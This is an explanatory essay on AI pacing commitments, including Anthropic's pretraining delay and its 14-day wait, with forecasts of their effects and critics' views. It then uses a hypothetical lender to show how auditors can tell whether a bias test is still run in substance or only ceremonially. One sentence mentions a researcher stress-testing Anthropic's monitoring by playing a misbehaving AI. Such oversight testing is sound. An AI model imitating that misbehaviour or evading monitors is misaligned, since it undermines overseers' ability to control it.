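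Observers can reasonably disagree about the delay because they started with different opinions of Anthropic. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had said in June that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Suppose one observer gives Anthropic a 10% chance of being serious about slowing down and another gives it 60%. If both think a delay like this is eight times as likely from a serious company as from one that isn't, the first should move to 47% and the second to 92%.

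The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and three days is about 7% of six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the figure. The estimated effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Although this seems inconsistent with the forecast, both could be right, since the next model might arrive several weeks late while more dangerous ones, which also depend on later research, arrive nearly on time.

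A less conspicuous promise by Anthropic could matter more. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Unlike the training delay, which happens once, the wait repeats with every new model. However, Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, and both estimates assume it becomes permanent.

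| Measure | Length | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later |
| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | 14 days | Research automation about 2 weeks later, superintelligence 37 days later |
| The longer wait that Amodei proposes for legislation | 60 days | Superintelligence 126 days later |

Some critics think these measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near a precipice in thick fog, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when it should stop the car. This criticism is about the size of the measures, so it would apply even if Anthropic were sincere.

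Days of postponement are also an incomplete measure of a delay whose stated purpose was better security and alignment. If 100 engineers used the six weeks to make the next model's weights much harder to steal, the forecast would not include that benefit. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders would learn most from a standard written beforehand and a report from the embedded evaluators on whether Anthropic met it. Without those, they could not tell whether a January start meant that the company had reached its goal or had decided to stop waiting.

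Discussing earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions (Fortune, 2026). Judging a company by a single sacrifice also introduces bias, because companies announce the sacrifices they make and keep quiet about those they decline to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes does not. A fair reviewer would have to count both kinds of decision, but outsiders mostly hear about the sacrifices a company makes.

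### The lender's bias test after a deletion

Suppose the lender has been running its quarterly test with the five-point limit, and NIST then deletes Measure 2.11. Four outcomes are possible a year later.

| Outcome | Procedure manual | Test log and report | When the gap exceeds five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Still describes a bias test | A new run every quarter | The head of credit chooses a remedy, and staff carry it out |
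| Renamed | Describes an "accuracy check across customer segments" | The same calculation under a new title | The same |
| Kept without consequences | Still describes a bias test | A new run every quarter | Nobody decides, or the lender accepts every gap in the same words |
| Stopped | May still describe a bias test | No new runs | Nobody knows |

The manual is the easiest record to obtain but the least useful, since it can look identical in three of the four cases. An auditor can use the test log to identify a lender that has stopped testing. A dishonest lender could write the reports afterwards, but the auditor can repeat the calculation on archived applications from one past quarter and compare the results. If the figures don't match, the auditor has reason to doubt the other reports too.

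A renamed test needs checking because its formula may have changed too. If the new "accuracy check" compares only applicants who would repay, the lender's 14-point gap disappears and nobody has to act. The lender might defend this as a better measure, and on some views of fairness it is. But it is a different test, and the auditor can discover the change only by reading the calculation.

The auditor can tell whether the test has consequences only from a quarter in which the gap was too large. If the chance of that is 30% each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the lender has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of going a whole year without one. Its records for that year would look the same whether or not the test had consequences. When there has been a large gap, the auditor can check the credit committee's minutes for a response and the list of model versions for a resulting change. A decision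 to retrain the model is weak evidence of consequences if the same version is still running six months later.

If there has been no large gap, the lender could run a drill. Somebody outside the team alters a copy of old applications so that the gap is nine points, feeds it into the test, and sees whether the report reaches the head of credit and what happens next. A METR researcher similarly tested Anthropic's monitoring by playing a misbehaving AI. Drills take little effort, and they test the part of the process that a ceremonial adopter is most likely to have neglected.

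Accepting a gap is harder to interpret, because version 1.0 of the AI RMF allows it. A test can still be serious if one gap is accepted for a specific reason, such as a temporary change in the mix of applicants. Six acceptances in a row with the same pasted explanation suggest that the head of credit has stopped reading the reports.

Few people could carry out any of these checks. A loan applicant sees at most a sentence on the lender's website. Bank examiners can ask for the records if the lender is a bank, and an investor can make access to them a condition of buying the lender's loans.

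### Companies that drop the word and keep the work

That sentence on the website can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a lender that removed it has stopped testing. Suppose 100 lenders tested for bias and advertised it before the deletion. A year later, 60 still test and 40 have stopped. Of the 60, 30 have removed the word "bias" from their websites on their lawyers' advice. Of the 40, 30 have removed it and 10 have forgotten to. Half of the lenders that removed the word therefore still test.

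| | Removed the word | Kept the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still test | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Stopped | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this invented example, a researcher who counted words would conclude that 60 lenders had stopped running the test, when only 40 had. The researcher would misclassify 40 individual lenders, 30 that still run the test without mentioning it and 10 that advertise a test they no longer run. The total is off by only 20 because these two kinds of error partly cancel out.

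Such a count would have given the wrong result for the employers that renamed their equal opportunity programmes in the 1980s, and perhaps for Anthropic when it took down its 2023 commitments.

Asking about the task avoids much of this problem. A surveyor could ask whether the lender compares approval rates between groups, when it last did so, and when a result last changed a decision. A lender can answer all three without using the word, but it will struggle to give dates if it has kept the word without making the comparisons.
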